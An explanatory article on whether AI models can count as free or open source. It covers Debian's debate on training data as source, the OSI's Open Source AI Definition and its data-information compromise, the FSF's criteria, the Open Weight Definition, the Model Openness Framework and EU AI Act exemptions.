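
A strict data requirement would exclude more than this one filter. Ansgar, a developer, pointed out that phishing mail does not come with a free licence, and ordinary mail rarely does. Allbery accepted that this kind of classifier therefore can't be free software. Hartman responded, "If that's true, then software freedom is wrong." Debian had always rejected particular programs because of their authors' choices, but Hartman argued that even an author wholly committed to freedom could never produce a good spam filter that qualified, because spammers would have to grant the necessary licences.

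That is a real cost of the strict view. Zacchiroli had argued that people would get the models anyway, so keeping them out of Debian protected nobody. Allbery replied that the same argument could be made for moving proprietary Nvidia drivers into main. Debian keeps some useful non-free files in their own archive section, non-free-firmware, and could do the same with models. Hartman would also have accepted a new section, as long as its name didn't suggest that the models in it were non-free.

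The table applies Hartman's text to some of the models discussed so far and to two smaller cases.

| Release | What upstream keeps private | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Little of substance | Yes |
| gpt-oss | Its base model and training data | Almost certainly not, since OpenAI would start from the base model to post-train it differently |
| GLM-5.2 | Its training data | Unclear: Zhipu might prefer the data for some changes and the weights for others |
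| A spam filter whose author deletes old mail | Nothing | Yes |
| A small project's fine-tune of GLM-5.2, with its fine-tuning data | Nothing | Yes, if the small project counts as upstream |

In the last two rows, the result depends heavily on who upstream is. Zhipu's own release might fail because Zhipu holds the data, while a hobbyist's version of the same model passes because the hobbyist never had the data. Hartman seems to have intended something like this, and wrote about wanting to reward projects that share their fine-tuning work and make it easy to swap one base model for another.

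LWN reader farnz raised a software case against it. Suppose a chip maker gives a device company a Linux kernel binary without the source. The device company can truthfully say it is passing on everything it has, but nobody would call the binary free. Another reader, Wol, replied that the GPL entitles the device company to the source, so the binary isn't really all it has. An MIT-licensed model comes with no such entitlement. Yet Zhipu's data exists whether or not a licence obliges Zhipu to share it. And if upstream means the original developer, the hobbyist's version should fail too.

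Hartman later considered dropping the final sentence because it would also exclude developers who hold data they cannot lawfully share. But without it, archive staff would have had to recognise bad faith for themselves, and a large company would have had to provide little more than a permissive licence and a fine-tuning script.

### What developers edit, and whether a work can have two sources

Both sides say that practitioners would agree with them. Ilu, a participant in Debian's debate, had heard several people in machine learning say that the source was the weights, but only Zhou say that it was the data. Soren Stoutner immediately wrote in to support Zhou's view.

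A poll on the Open Source Initiative's forum suggests the opposite of Ilu's impression. The thread *What does "preferred form" really mean in Open Source?* reports that 87% of voters chose training data and 13% chose the weights when asked which form a practitioner would modify. Only 15 people voted, so the split was 13 to 2. Even with a random sample, that result would be compatible with true support for training data of about 60% to 98%, and these voters were self-selected people who cared about the definition. The poll also asked what voters thought practitioners preferred, which is weaker evidence than what practitioners do, and the reported results include no option for using both.

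Developers use both weights and data, as Ai2 did with Olmo 3. A reader of *Back to basics*, danielthompson, suggests that the choice depends on the change. In this view, removing a hateful bias is better done by filtering the data and training again, while a group that the model merely under-represents could be added by training further from the existing weights. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments support filtering and retraining for removal, at least for knowledge that a filter can recognise.

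The preference may also shift as methods improve. farnz mentions Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's model that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation because researchers had strengthened the model's internal representation of it. If such methods become precise enough, developers might edit models directly and use training data only to build the initial model. That is still a long way off for most changes, but if it happened, a definition that permanently names the data as the source would become outdated.

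The GPL refers to "the" preferred form, which seems to require choosing one. Stoutner called training data "one of the preferred forms", and ordinary software could also have more than one. For example, a designer might regularly correct a logo's lettering in the layered file and retouch its colours in the flat image. In such a case, Poli would accept either form if people prefer them equally, while the contributor to the forum thread would require everything that the builders themselves prefer to use.

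Poli's rule works well when either form lets people do the same job, as with two file formats that convert into each other without loss. Weights and data don't convert into each other, and each is better for different changes. A developer who publishes only one keeps an advantage over everyone else, which a test based on upstream's practice is supposed to prevent. So for large models whose developers work from both, the better reading is that both are part of the source. On the same reading, the weights are enough for a spam filter whose author has deleted the old mail, because no other form is left to share. Hartman, who keeps a good part of the mail, thought the DFSG would require sharing it along with the filter.

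Mahinovs's *Draft* (2025), a ballot text, offered a way to avoid distributing the training data. It treats the data as an intermediate product, like the generated parser, and defines the source as "Training Data Information", a description of what the data was and how the developer obtained and processed it. It does not name the weights as source, although Mahinovs had argued that specialists prefer to modify them. A model too expensive to reproduce would also have to come with a practical way to modify it directly. Mahinovs took the term "Training Data Information" from the Open Source Initiative's AI definition, and also suggested that Debian could simply endorse that definition.

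The proposal fits some of what developers do. Ai2's team modified filtering rules and mixing proportions and let software rebuild the corpus, rather than editing billions of web pages by hand. The corpus is a disposable intermediate product only if other people can rebuild it. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so they could use Ai2's code to recreate much of Olmo 3's web data. Mahinovs suggests using checksums to confirm that they have the same version. They couldn't recreate a company's private chat logs, even from a detailed description, because they would have nothing to run the rules on.

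## The Open Source AI Definition and its compromise on data

Mahinovs's idea of describing the training data instead of distributing it comes from the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID). The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of the definition on 28 October 2024, about six months before Zhou's proposal to Debian. Under the definition, weights alone are not the source of a model, but a developer can call a model open source without publishing all of its training data.

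### What version 1.0 requires

The definition begins with the four freedoms and makes access to the preferred form a precondition for them. For a machine-learning system, the Open Source Initiative says that this form has three parts, and the developer must supply all of them:

- data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system;
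- the parameters, such as weights.

The data information must include a complete description of all the training data, even data that the developer can't share. The description must cover where the data came from, what it covers, and how the developer selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, free or paid, and state where to get it.

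The code must fully specify how the developer processed the data and ran the training, including the settings. For Olmo 3, this would include the web-page filters and the learning-rate schedule. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as something the parameters "might include".

Code needs a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), while parameters and data information need OSI-approved "terms". The OSI chose the looser word because nobody yet knows which legal instrument, if any, applies to model weights. The terms must still let everyone use, study, modify and share the model, and they may include copyleft.

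These requirements also apply when a developer releases only a model's weights. To count as "Open Source weights", they must come with the data information and code used to produce them. So the weights of GLM-5.2, though open and MIT-licensed, are not Open Source weights under the OSI's definition.

This rule seems to exclude most fine-tunes as well. A hobbyist's fine-tune of GLM-5.2 would probably have qualified under Hartman's text for Debian, but it probably fails the OSAID because Zhipu's undisclosed data and code also helped to produce its weights. The definition has no separate rule for fine-tunes, though, so the hobbyist could argue that only the last stage of training counts.

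### The skilled person and the equivalent system

The OSI took the "skilled person" from legal usage, where it means someone with the current knowledge, experience and competence to do a particular job. Patent law similarly requires an inventor to disclose enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention, and examiners and courts decide whether a disclosure is good enough. Nobody makes that decision under the OSAID, because the OSI approves legal terms and does not review individual AI systems.

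The definition also doesn't specify how close a "substantially equivalent" system has to be. The phrase can't mean identical, since even Ai2 would not get the same weights back from the same data. It might mean similar scores on standard tests, but then a rebuilt model could count as equivalent while lacking what an auditor is looking for. In Allbery's example, a developer trains a model to advertise its products. Someone who rebuilt the model from an honest-looking description would get one without the advertising, and ordinary tests might show no difference.

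Few people can afford to apply the test by retraining a large model, so in practice they will read the documentation and judge whether it would be enough. A reply in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* defended an earlier draft of this wording as "vague on purpose", so that it would survive changes in technology, but clear in its intention to let practitioners retrain and improve a model.

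### Four classes of training data

In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes by what the law allows people to do with it. An open-source model may use all four. The table's examples of public and obtainable data are illustrations.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must release, according to the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, keep, modify and pass on | The data itself |
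| Public | Data that others can inspect while it stays available, such as an ordinary web page | Full details of where to get it, and a description in case it disappears |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, perhaps by paying, such as a commercial news archive | Full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer can't share for explainable reasons, such as patients' records | A description detailed enough for a hospital to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients |

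The FAQ's statement in the first row that open data "must be shared" goes further than the definition, which requires only descriptions of the data and lists of where to find it. The OSI's later summaries differ again. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives the requirement as the complete training data, or detailed information when distribution isn't possible. By September 2026 the OSI was describing the requirement as either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built it, with no condition on the second option.

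The difference hardly matters for a copy of Wikipedia, since a link is nearly as good as the file, but it matters a lot for data that a developer has made. Suppose a company pays people to write 50,000 example answers for post-training. It owns the answers, so neither privacy nor copyright law stops it from publishing them, but they are not on the web or for sale. The FAQ includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, which would cover these answers, while the definition's own wording requires only a good description of them. This is a large gap, because companies have strong commercial reasons to keep such data private.

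### How the data requirement changed between drafts

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began work on the question in 2022. In early 2023 it suggested a process like the one that had produced GPLv3, ending in 2025. According to its account of the drafting, its partners unanimously worried that this was too slow. Companies were already misusing the term "open source AI", and European regulators might write their own definition. The board set a deadline of October 2024. It also required the definition to have support from AI developers, users and people affected by AI, and to come with examples of existing systems that met it.

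In February 2024, four groups with 32 volunteers in all each studied one system: the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, and the computer-vision library OpenCV. The members voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. Their votes put training code, inference code, the architecture and the parameters in the "required" category, data-processing code in "likely required", and training datasets in "maybe required". The OSI set its cutoff between "likely required" and "maybe required". It has described this choice as arbitrary, made to see what would happen if training data were not required.

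The vote is weak evidence of what practitioners prefer. The groups were small, and only the Llama 2 group could vote against a component, although the OSI got the same result when it recounted without those votes. Two of that group's eight members worked for Meta, which makes Llama 2, but Zhou and Zacchiroli were also members, so the group was hardly one-sided.

The wording then became stricter in stages. Version 0.0.7.1 asked for "data transparency", meaning sufficiently detailed information on how the developer trained the system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 29 April 2024, the drafters renamed this "data information" in version 0.0.8 after a legal review in Gothenburg and other feedback. Version 0.0.8 asked for enough detail to recreate an equivalent system "using the same or similar data". The Open Source Initiative listed the training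 datasets as optional, though it would appreciate their inclusion.

That listing drew much of the criticism, and the optional list was gone by October. The release candidate of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* required a "detailed description" of all the data, including unshareable data, and the two lists of sources. The final version changed "detailed" to "complete". It also required the code to specify how the developer processed and filtered the data itself, whereas the candidate had referred to processing the data information.

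Eighteen specialists from 15 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024 to discuss how open-source AI projects should design, license and regulate training datasets. Their recommendations went into a separate white paper, so the OSI finished the definition while the discussion of data continued.

### Which models passed the trial

Between May and July 2024, volunteers checked 13 systems whose developers called them open. The OSI later published these results, which also include StarCoder2, a model missing from its list of the 13:

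| Result | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (X), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

The middle row shows that openness about data isn't enough to meet the definition. BLOOM's licence forbids, among other things, using the model to harass or defame others. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes such clauses as common in AI licences. The OSI rejects them because they limit the freedom to use a system for any purpose.

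The trial shows that the draft sorted models roughly as the OSI hoped. It can't show much more, because the drafters started by asking whether a definition that left out training data would include Pythia and exclude Llama, Grok and Phi. Most volunteers couldn't finish their reviews because they couldn't find the necessary documents. LLM360 assessed its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer, EleutherAI. Llama 2 failed even though two of its four reviewers came from Meta.

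Reviewers could also disagree about what counted as enough information. *Explaining the concept of Data information*, an earlier Open Source Initiative post defending version 0.0.8, included Falcon among the models that would fail even with a better licence, because its developer hadn't shared data information. In the final results, Falcon needed only a better licence to pass.

McDuff and colleagues seem to contradict the trial. They write that very few models meet the OSAID, and that OLMo 2 and T5, for example, would not. They say this in a single sentence, without giving reasons, in a paper about something else. It is hard to see what OLMo 2 would be missing. The same paper reports that Ai2 moved Dolma, the dataset behind the first OLMo, to an open licence, which allowed Ai2 to release the OLMo models under Apache 2.0. The remark about OLMo 2 may be a mistake.

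They may have a point about T5. Only one volunteer reviewed it, and the volunteers worked from versions 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, which required less than the final text. The trial didn't settle whether Google's documentation amounts to a "complete description of all data". The OSI calls the results "not certifications of any kind", though it still describes Olmo as Open Source AI.

### Applying the definition to GLM-5.2 and Olmo 3

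The table applies version 1.0 to the two models that have served as examples so far.

| Step | GLM-5.2 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Do the terms allow any use? | Yes, under the MIT licence | Yes, under Apache 2.0 |
| Are the parameters available? | Yes, the final weights | Yes, with the base model and intermediate checkpoints |
| Is the code complete? | No. The code to run the model is public, but not all the code that processed the data and trained it | Yes, including data processing, settings and post-training |
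| Is there a complete description of the data? | No | Yes, and most of the data as well |
| Could a skilled person build an equivalent? | No | Probably, given the money |
| Result | Fails | Passes, on any ordinary reading |

GLM-5.2 does not meet the definition's requirements for code and data information. Zhipu's technical report on GLM-5 gives some training details, such as how much text Zhipu used to introduce an attention mechanism that needs less compute, but nobody can work out from such totals which documents to collect. All the releases in Mozilla's survey also fell short on data.

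To meet the definition, Zhipu would have to publish its training and filtering code, describe its data completely, and list the sources that other people can access. It would not have to retrain the model, and might not have to publish any of the training documents. This would take little engineering work, but competitors could learn from the list what the model was trained on, and copyright holders could find out whether their work was used and sue.

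Most of Olmo 3's training corpus is web text, which the definition classes as public because its authors never licensed it for reuse. Ai2 therefore only had to disclose which Common Crawl snapshots it used and how it processed them, but it also published the processed text. If a court ordered Ai2 to take that text down, Olmo 3 should still meet the definition, because people could rebuild most of the web portion from Common Crawl with Ai2's code.

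Olmo 3 could still fail a very strict reading of the definition, because its tokenizer comes from OpenAI's cl100k, whose vocabulary OpenAI derived from text it has never published. If "all data used for training" includes that text, Ai2 can't describe the data completely. This reading seems too strict, since the OSI lists tokenizers under code, as supporting libraries, but the definition doesn't rule it out.

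### Is data information a loophole?

In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, published three days after the release, Bradley Kühn (2024) objected that the public can't reproduce the science behind a model if its developer may withhold the training set. Kühn works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that defends users' rights under free-software licences. In *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*, Barker (2024) had made a similar complaint about the release candidate. Barker argued that asking for data information instead of the complete training data defeats the definition's goals and could also reduce respect for the older Open Source Definition.

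The worry is that a company could train mainly on private data, publish its code and a long description of the data, and claim the label, even though nobody else could build the model. Strictly, the definition rules this out, because data information is insufficient, however long it is, if no skilled person could use it to build an equivalent system. But the OSI has declined to judge whether the information is sufficient, so a company can claim the label with a poor description, and critics can only object in public.

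The OSI replies that it never required reproducibility for software either. The Open Source Definition lets a developer publish source code that nobody can compile into exactly the same binary, and other groups are free to demand more. The comparison supports the OSI's position on retraining, since no one gets identical weights back anyway, but it is weaker support for its position on data that can't be shared. A programmer who can't reproduce a binary exactly still has every line of the source, while someone with only a description of private documents can't search them, filter them or check them for a planted back door.

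The OSI also compares its approach to the GPL's exception for system libraries. The comparison holds for public and obtainable data, which other people can get themselves, much as the payroll firm's customers can get a C library, but not for unshareable data, which only the developer has.

How useful a description is depends on the data. A second hospital with its own patients might be able to train a comparable model from a precise account of how the first hospital chose and labelled its scans. The OSI gives another example, a model trained on posts licensed from Reddit, which qualifies if the developer explains enough for someone else to build an equivalent from Reddit posts in Common Crawl. A description of a chatbot company's private conversations is of little use, because nobody else has a similar collection. The definition applies the same test in each case, whether a skilled person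 could build an equivalent, and leaves the developer to judge whether the model passes.

### Privacy, copyright and text mining

The main defence of the compromise is legal. Felix Reda, a copyright specialist and former member of the European Parliament, set it out in the Open Source Initiative's *Copyright law makes a case for requiring data information*. Open-source licensing assumes that the person who releases a program owns the rights to it or has obtained them from the owner, but AI developers often train lawfully on work they don't own. Copyright law in the EU, Japan and Singapore has exceptions for text and data mining, and the EU's exceptions allow people to copy works for this purpose but not to put the copies online.

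Reda gives the example of a model trained on public web pages, with every version on record. No author has opted out, but the authors have kept all their rights. EU law allows training on these pages but not republishing them. The developer could still state which version of each page it used, when it fetched the page and how it split the text into tokens. A skilled person could then collect the same pages and repeat the work, without either of them breaking the law. If the OSAID required developers to release the dataset itself, the model could never qualify, even though others could reproduce it.

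Using only public domain works wouldn't solve the problem, because copyright terms differ between countries. The first version of Mickey Mouse is out of copyright in the United States but not in Germany, because of an 1892 treaty. Publishing a dataset on the web has to be legal everywhere people can download it, whereas copying has to be legal only where it happens.

The OSI also gives practical examples of the problems with requiring a model's training data. The Pile, the dataset behind Pythia, went offline after a copyright complaint. It appeared to be legal to share in Japan, but its status in the EU was unclear. If the definition required the dataset, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, and might stop being open source once the file disappeared. In federated learning, many devices train a model on their own data to protect privacy, so the developer never has a dataset to publish.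 Patients may also let researchers train a medical model on their records without agreeing to have those records published.

These arguments show convincingly that a rule requiring all the data would exclude many lawfully trained models, but not that those models should be called open source. On Allbery's view, the cat classifier still has no free source, even if its training was lawful. The two sides disagree less about copyright than about what the label is for. Reda wants open-source developers to be able to use the same legal exceptions as proprietary ones. For Allbery and Kühn, the label is a promise to the recipient, who doesn't benefit from the developer having a good reason to withhold the data.

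The OSI expects that a strict rule on data would leave only a tiny niche of useful models. A contributor to the forum thread *Training data access* expected little beyond toy and research models, and argued that open source has always relied on limits to copyright, such as fair use in the United States. Open datasets have grown since then, and in 2025 the OSI pointed to EleutherAI's Common Pile as a truly open one. If models trained on such data became good enough for most users, the practical case for the compromise would be much weaker, though the medical case would remain.

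### Was the definition premature?

Kühn would have preferred the OSI to publish its text as recommendations. The Open Source Definition drew on Debian's independent work and appeared at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs such as the GNU C Compiler. In 2024, by contrast, the OSI had only a handful of language models to examine. Kühn argues that the OSI biased itself towards accepting whatever the first developers had done by insisting that some existing systems pass. Novelists, painters and musicians, whose work is in the training sets, had no real part in the drafting. Kühn's ideal is fully public and freely licensed data, but Kühn isn't certain the line should be drawn there and thinks finding the right place will take at least ten years.

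The OSI answers that waiting would have done harm, because companies and lawmakers were going to use the term anyway. OpenForum Europe, a policy group that backed the definition, accepted that parts of it needed more work but thought it already covered the main real cases. The requirement for examples also had a narrower effect than Kühn suggests. It led the OSI away from demanding training data, but the resulting definition still excludes nearly all the best-known open-weight models, whose makers would have gained most from a lenient one.

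About a year later, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, told the news site FOSS Force that the OSAID had failed in its aim of reducing "openwashing", the practice of calling products open when they aren't. The OSI still complained of openwashing in its own anniversary report, and most AI vendors, Meta above all, had not accepted its authority. Perens thinks the original definition applies to AI perfectly well. Amanda Brock, who runs the British industry body OpenUK, would rather keep separate definitions for software, data and models, and blames the OSAID for encouraging others to invent their own.

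The OSI noted in its 2025 report that IBM and DeepSeek were releasing progressively more training code for Granite and R1. It is hard to credit the definition with this, since developers had other reasons to publish. GLM-5.2 suggests that the most capable open models are still some way from meeting the definition.

Perens also objected that an assistant that remembers conversations turns its users into contributors, who would have to make their chats public for the model to be open source. This objection seems weaker, because an assistant can keep its memory in a separate store that never affects the weights, and then the chats aren't training data. If the developer does train on them, they fall into the unshareable class, which the compromise was made to cover.

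### The OSI's position in late 2026

On 16 September 2026, after a summer of public debate in which many businesses defended open-weight models, the Open Source Initiative restated its view that open weights are better than closed models because they let people choose where to run a model and fine-tune it on their own data. It also said that open weights limit how far users can modify a model and don't let them study it fully. The claim about study has better support than the one about modification, because outsiders have found many ways to modify a model without the developer's data but no substitute for searching that data.

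The OSI has also reopened discussion of the definition. It held the first of its Open Source AI Salons in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October, after the All Things Open conference, and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. Its invitation, *Open Source AI Salon*, describes a day of discussion on the definition's impact and how to apply it in practice. The OSI organised the Raleigh meeting with Duke University, partly to help set its own research agenda, according to its *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026*.

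Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is still the current text. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) page invites people to help shape the definition's future and identify where they agree and disagree. The salons are small and follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. On 10 November the Initiative published a post on the first salon, "Shaping the OSAID, Together".

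Kühn predicted in 2024 that the OSI would manage only small updates, because it would be nearly impossible to tell people who relied on version 1.0 that their systems were no longer open source. So far, few well-known models would lose the label under a stricter definition. A rule that developers must publish their data wherever the law allows would match the FAQ and leave Olmo 3 unaffected, but a rule that all the data must carry a free licence, like Glaser's for Debian, would exclude Olmo 3 too.

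## Other definitions and the EU AI Act

Several other bodies have tried to define when a model is open. The Free Software Foundation requires more of developers than the OSAID does. The Open Weight Definition requires less and gives the models that meet it a separate name. The Linux Foundation grades releases on a scale. The European Union's AI Act has the most practical force, because developers whose models fit its description of open source have fewer legal duties.

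### The Free Software Foundation's criteria

The foundation wrote the preferred-form test, but it hasn't tried to decide which part of a model is the preferred form. Zoë Kooyman, its executive director, and Krzysztof Siewicz, its licensing and compliance manager, presented its thinking at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels in February 2025. According to their slides, *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, the parts of a machine-learning application that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. They start instead from the purpose of source code, which is to give people control over their own computing, and ask what users of a model need to have that control. This lets the foundation demand both the weights and the data without deciding which is the source.

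In a statement quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*, the foundation refuses to call an application free unless all its training data, and the scripts that process it, give users the four freedoms. Neither a description of the data nor a link to a commercial archive would be enough. Taken literally, this requirement makes almost every language model nonfree. Even Olmo 3 fails because of its unlicensed web pages, as it would have under Glaser's proposal to Debian.

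The talk *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025) argued that further training from the existing weights doesn't give users enough control, because it may not remove a bias the model has already learned. Experiments by O'Brien and colleagues partly support this, since the knowledge they had suppressed came back after fine-tuning. But those experiments concerned facts, not bias, and the speakers listed the point among their open questions.

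They also warned against basing the standard on large language models. Many machine-learning systems are small enough for their developers to publish the data, and an exception for the largest systems would weaken the standard for all of them. This is a fair point about cost, but a small system can have the same legal problem as a large one, as Hartman's spam filter does.

The foundation does make an allowance for some nonfree models. A developer may have a valid moral reason to withhold data, as with personal medical records. The foundation would still call the application nonfree, but it might consider using it excusable if

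- it helps with a specialised job that is vital to society, such as diagnosing disease;
- its software components are free;
- users receive it in a form that reasonably and flexibly supports incremental training, retraining from scratch, or both.

Because the last condition uses "or", a hospital that received only the weights of a diagnostic model, with free software to fine-tune it, could apparently meet that condition. The foundation also says that incremental training alone doesn't make a model free, but the two positions are consistent if a model can be ethical to use without being free. A model that Zhipu or Meta keeps partly private for commercial reasons wouldn't qualify, since the allowance depends on why the developer withholds the data.

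At FOSDEM an audience member raised the harder case of a system that detects images of child abuse, whose training set nobody could responsibly publish. The speakers replied that a nonfree system may sometimes be justifiable, but they would not invent a category of "almost free". They hoped a hard line would push people to find methods that avoid the dilemma. Under the OSAID, the developer could describe the images instead of publishing them and still call the system open source. The speakers said they did not support the OSI's conclusion.

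The foundation seems not to have published final criteria. The speakers set no deadline but expected the work to take less than "years". Twenty-two months later, the 1 December issue of the foundation's newsletter, *Free Software Supporter* (2026), lists no criteria for machine learning. An undated page, the Free Software Directory's *Machine Learning Team*, describes the work as still in progress. Meanwhile, when the foundation lists a machine-learning application in the directory, its catalogue of free programs, it judges only the software. It could therefore list a program that runs GLM-5.2 without taking a position on the model.

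### The judgement on "Responsible AI" licences

The foundation has been quicker to judge licences. Responsible AI licences (RAIL) let people use and share a model but forbid certain harmful uses, such as surveillance or crime prediction. BLOOM is released under one, and McDuff and colleagues found similar restrictions on Meta's Llama models, Google's Gemma models and many of DeepSeek's.

In April 2026 the Free Software Foundation's licensing manager called "Responsible AI" licences unethical, and nonfree because free software must allow any use. The post, quoted in *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* on the news site Slashdot, also argues that these licences don't require developers to provide any of what users need. It lists those needs as the complete training inputs, the training settings, the trained model, and the source code for training,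 testing and running it. This list is the closest the foundation has come to a checklist. Under a "Responsible AI" licence, a company can withhold most of these items, forbid certain uses, and present the release as the ethical choice.

Many people disagree with the foundation about the restrictions themselves. One Slashdot reader replied that governments hold data the public doesn't, and could use powerful software to do irreversible harm. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital regulation, prefers highly open models whose licences prohibit unethical use. The foundation answers that such terms also prevent good uses of a program, and that society should fight injustice by other means, including strong copyleft.

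Little is known about whether the clauses prevent any harm, and McDuff and colleagues call for research on it. The foundation's claim about the word "free" is better supported. The OSI also rejects use restrictions, so a RAIL model fails both organisations' definitions, whatever data is released with it.

### The Open Weight Definition

Some people who regard the data as the source still want a respectable name for models that come without it. One is Sam Johnston, who had argued for a data requirement in Debian's debate and convenes the Open Source Alliance. The group published a draft Open Weight Definition in January 2025 and announced it at the AI Action Summit in Paris the next month (Open Source Alliance, *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”*, 2025). The licensing lawyer Heather Meeker had already begun a similar project in 2023 with the investment firm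 OSS Capital. In *Toward an Open Weights Definition* (2023), she argued that weights needed their own standard, close to the four freedoms but written for neural networks.

The draft's sponsors adapted the Open Source Definition with as few changes as possible. Most of the draft's ten criteria concern the licence, which must let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the weights for any purpose. The developer must make the final weights available, preferably as a free download. The criteria don't require training data, training code, or even the tokenizer and inference code that Michaelov and colleagues expect of any open-weight release.

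The Open Source Definition requires source code to be the form in which a programmer would *modify* the program, whereas the draft requires weights to be the form in which a practitioner would *use* them. The difference matters for OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI published most of its weights at 4 bits, which is how people normally run the model, so the release seems to meet the draft's test. Under a test based on modification, the result would depend on whether OpenAI kept a more precise copy to train from.

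The draft therefore avoids the argument over what the source of a model is, as its sponsors acknowledge. OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, the project's repository, calls the training data the true source and advises developers to write "Open Weight" instead of "Open Source" when the data is unavailable or not appropriately licensed. *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity* (Bridgwater, 2025) describes the draft as protecting the freedoms to use and share a model, but not necessarily to study or modify it.

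Bridgwater accepts that users can fine-tune an open-weight model but understates how far they can modify it, saying they can't fully remove what it learned or re-architect it entirely. The evidence supports the limit on removing what a model learned, but outsiders have made several architectural changes without the developer's data.

The term "open-weight" is used much more widely than the draft definition. People often call Kimi K3 open-weight, but it would probably not meet the definition, because large companies that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who prefers separate definitions for each component, welcomed the draft. FOSS Force calls it the most thorough definition so far but more theoretical than practical. The repository still labels it "Draft v0.1".

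### The Model Openness Framework

A pass-or-fail definition treats a developer who publishes only the weights the same as one who publishes everything except a few datasets. The Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts many large open-source projects, has backed a graded system instead. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates two qualities that are often both described as "open". Completeness is which artefacts a developer releases, and openness is how freely the licences let people use them.

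BLOOM and GPT-J, a model from EleutherAI, show why it helps to judge completeness and openness separately. An earlier scale counted both models as open. White and colleagues call GPT-J open because EleutherAI released it under Apache 2.0, but they call BLOOM only "source-available" because its licence restricts use. BLOOM's release is still strong on completeness, despite being weak on openness, because its developers published a great deal.

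The framework has three classes, each of which adds to the one below:

- **Class III, Open Model**: the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including evaluation results and a description of the data;
- **Class II, Open Tooling**: also the code for training, running and evaluating the model;
- **Class I, Open Science**: also the training datasets, the code that processed them and the intermediate checkpoints.

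A developer can describe its release with the Model Openness Tool, which applies the framework. The scale is useful to buyers and researchers who want to know what a release contains. It sets no threshold for calling a model "open source", and a company could advertise the bottom class as proof of openness.

White and colleagues also argue that open-source licences cover a model's architecture, which is code, but not its parameters, which are data and fit better under open-data licences. If they are right, weights are neither source code nor object code in the usual sense, and a software licence such as MIT suits them poorly. On licensing in practice, they cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence, and they report that people republish fine-tunes of restricted models under Apache 2.0 without the right to do so.

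The Linux Foundation has since written a licence for models, OpenMDW. According to *Слово «open» стало любимым маркетингом ИИ* (Antipov, 2026), version 1.1 puts the architecture, weights, data, documentation and code under a single set of terms. The licence applies only to what the developer chooses to publish, so it can't make a release more complete. Nvidia has adopted it for model families that include Nemotron. In August 2026 the Linux Foundation submitted the licence to the OSI. If the OSI approves it, developers will have a ready-made licence that meets the OSAID's requirement for "OSI-approved terms".

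In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries agreed on principles that also treat openness as a spectrum and consider use restrictions, weights, inference code, training code and training data separately. The ministers advise against calling a model simply "open" when a more precise label is available.

### What the EU AI Act requires of open-source models

The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024, almost three months before the OSI released version 1.0 of the OSAID. The Act in effect has its own definition of open source, which does not depend on the preferred form.

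The Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the main duties, and paragraph 2 lifts some of them for a model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. To qualify, the provider must also publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and how to use it. The Act doesn't require the provider to publish the training data, the training code or the intermediate checkpoints.

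The exemption covers only part of what the Act requires:

| Duty | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on the model | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is outside it | No | Yes |
| Follow a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
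| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |

Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) lists two exempt duties, the first two in the table. In Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the exemption also covers the Article 54 duty to appoint a representative. That duty would matter to Ai2 and Zhipu, since neither is based in the EU.

The copyright policy must include a way to identify and respect authors' opt-outs from text and data mining. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the Commission's AI Office. Lawmakers kept these two duties because an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the training data, according to Recital 104 in the Act's preamble. They therefore assumed that a model could be open source even if its developer withheld the training data, a view the Free Software Foundation rejects.

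The training summary also contains much less than the data information the OSAID requires. It is mainly meant to help people such as copyright holders enforce their rights, and according to the Act's preamble it should be broad in coverage rather than technically detailed. A newspaper might learn from it that a developer had trained on its site, but a skilled person could not use it to build an equivalent model.

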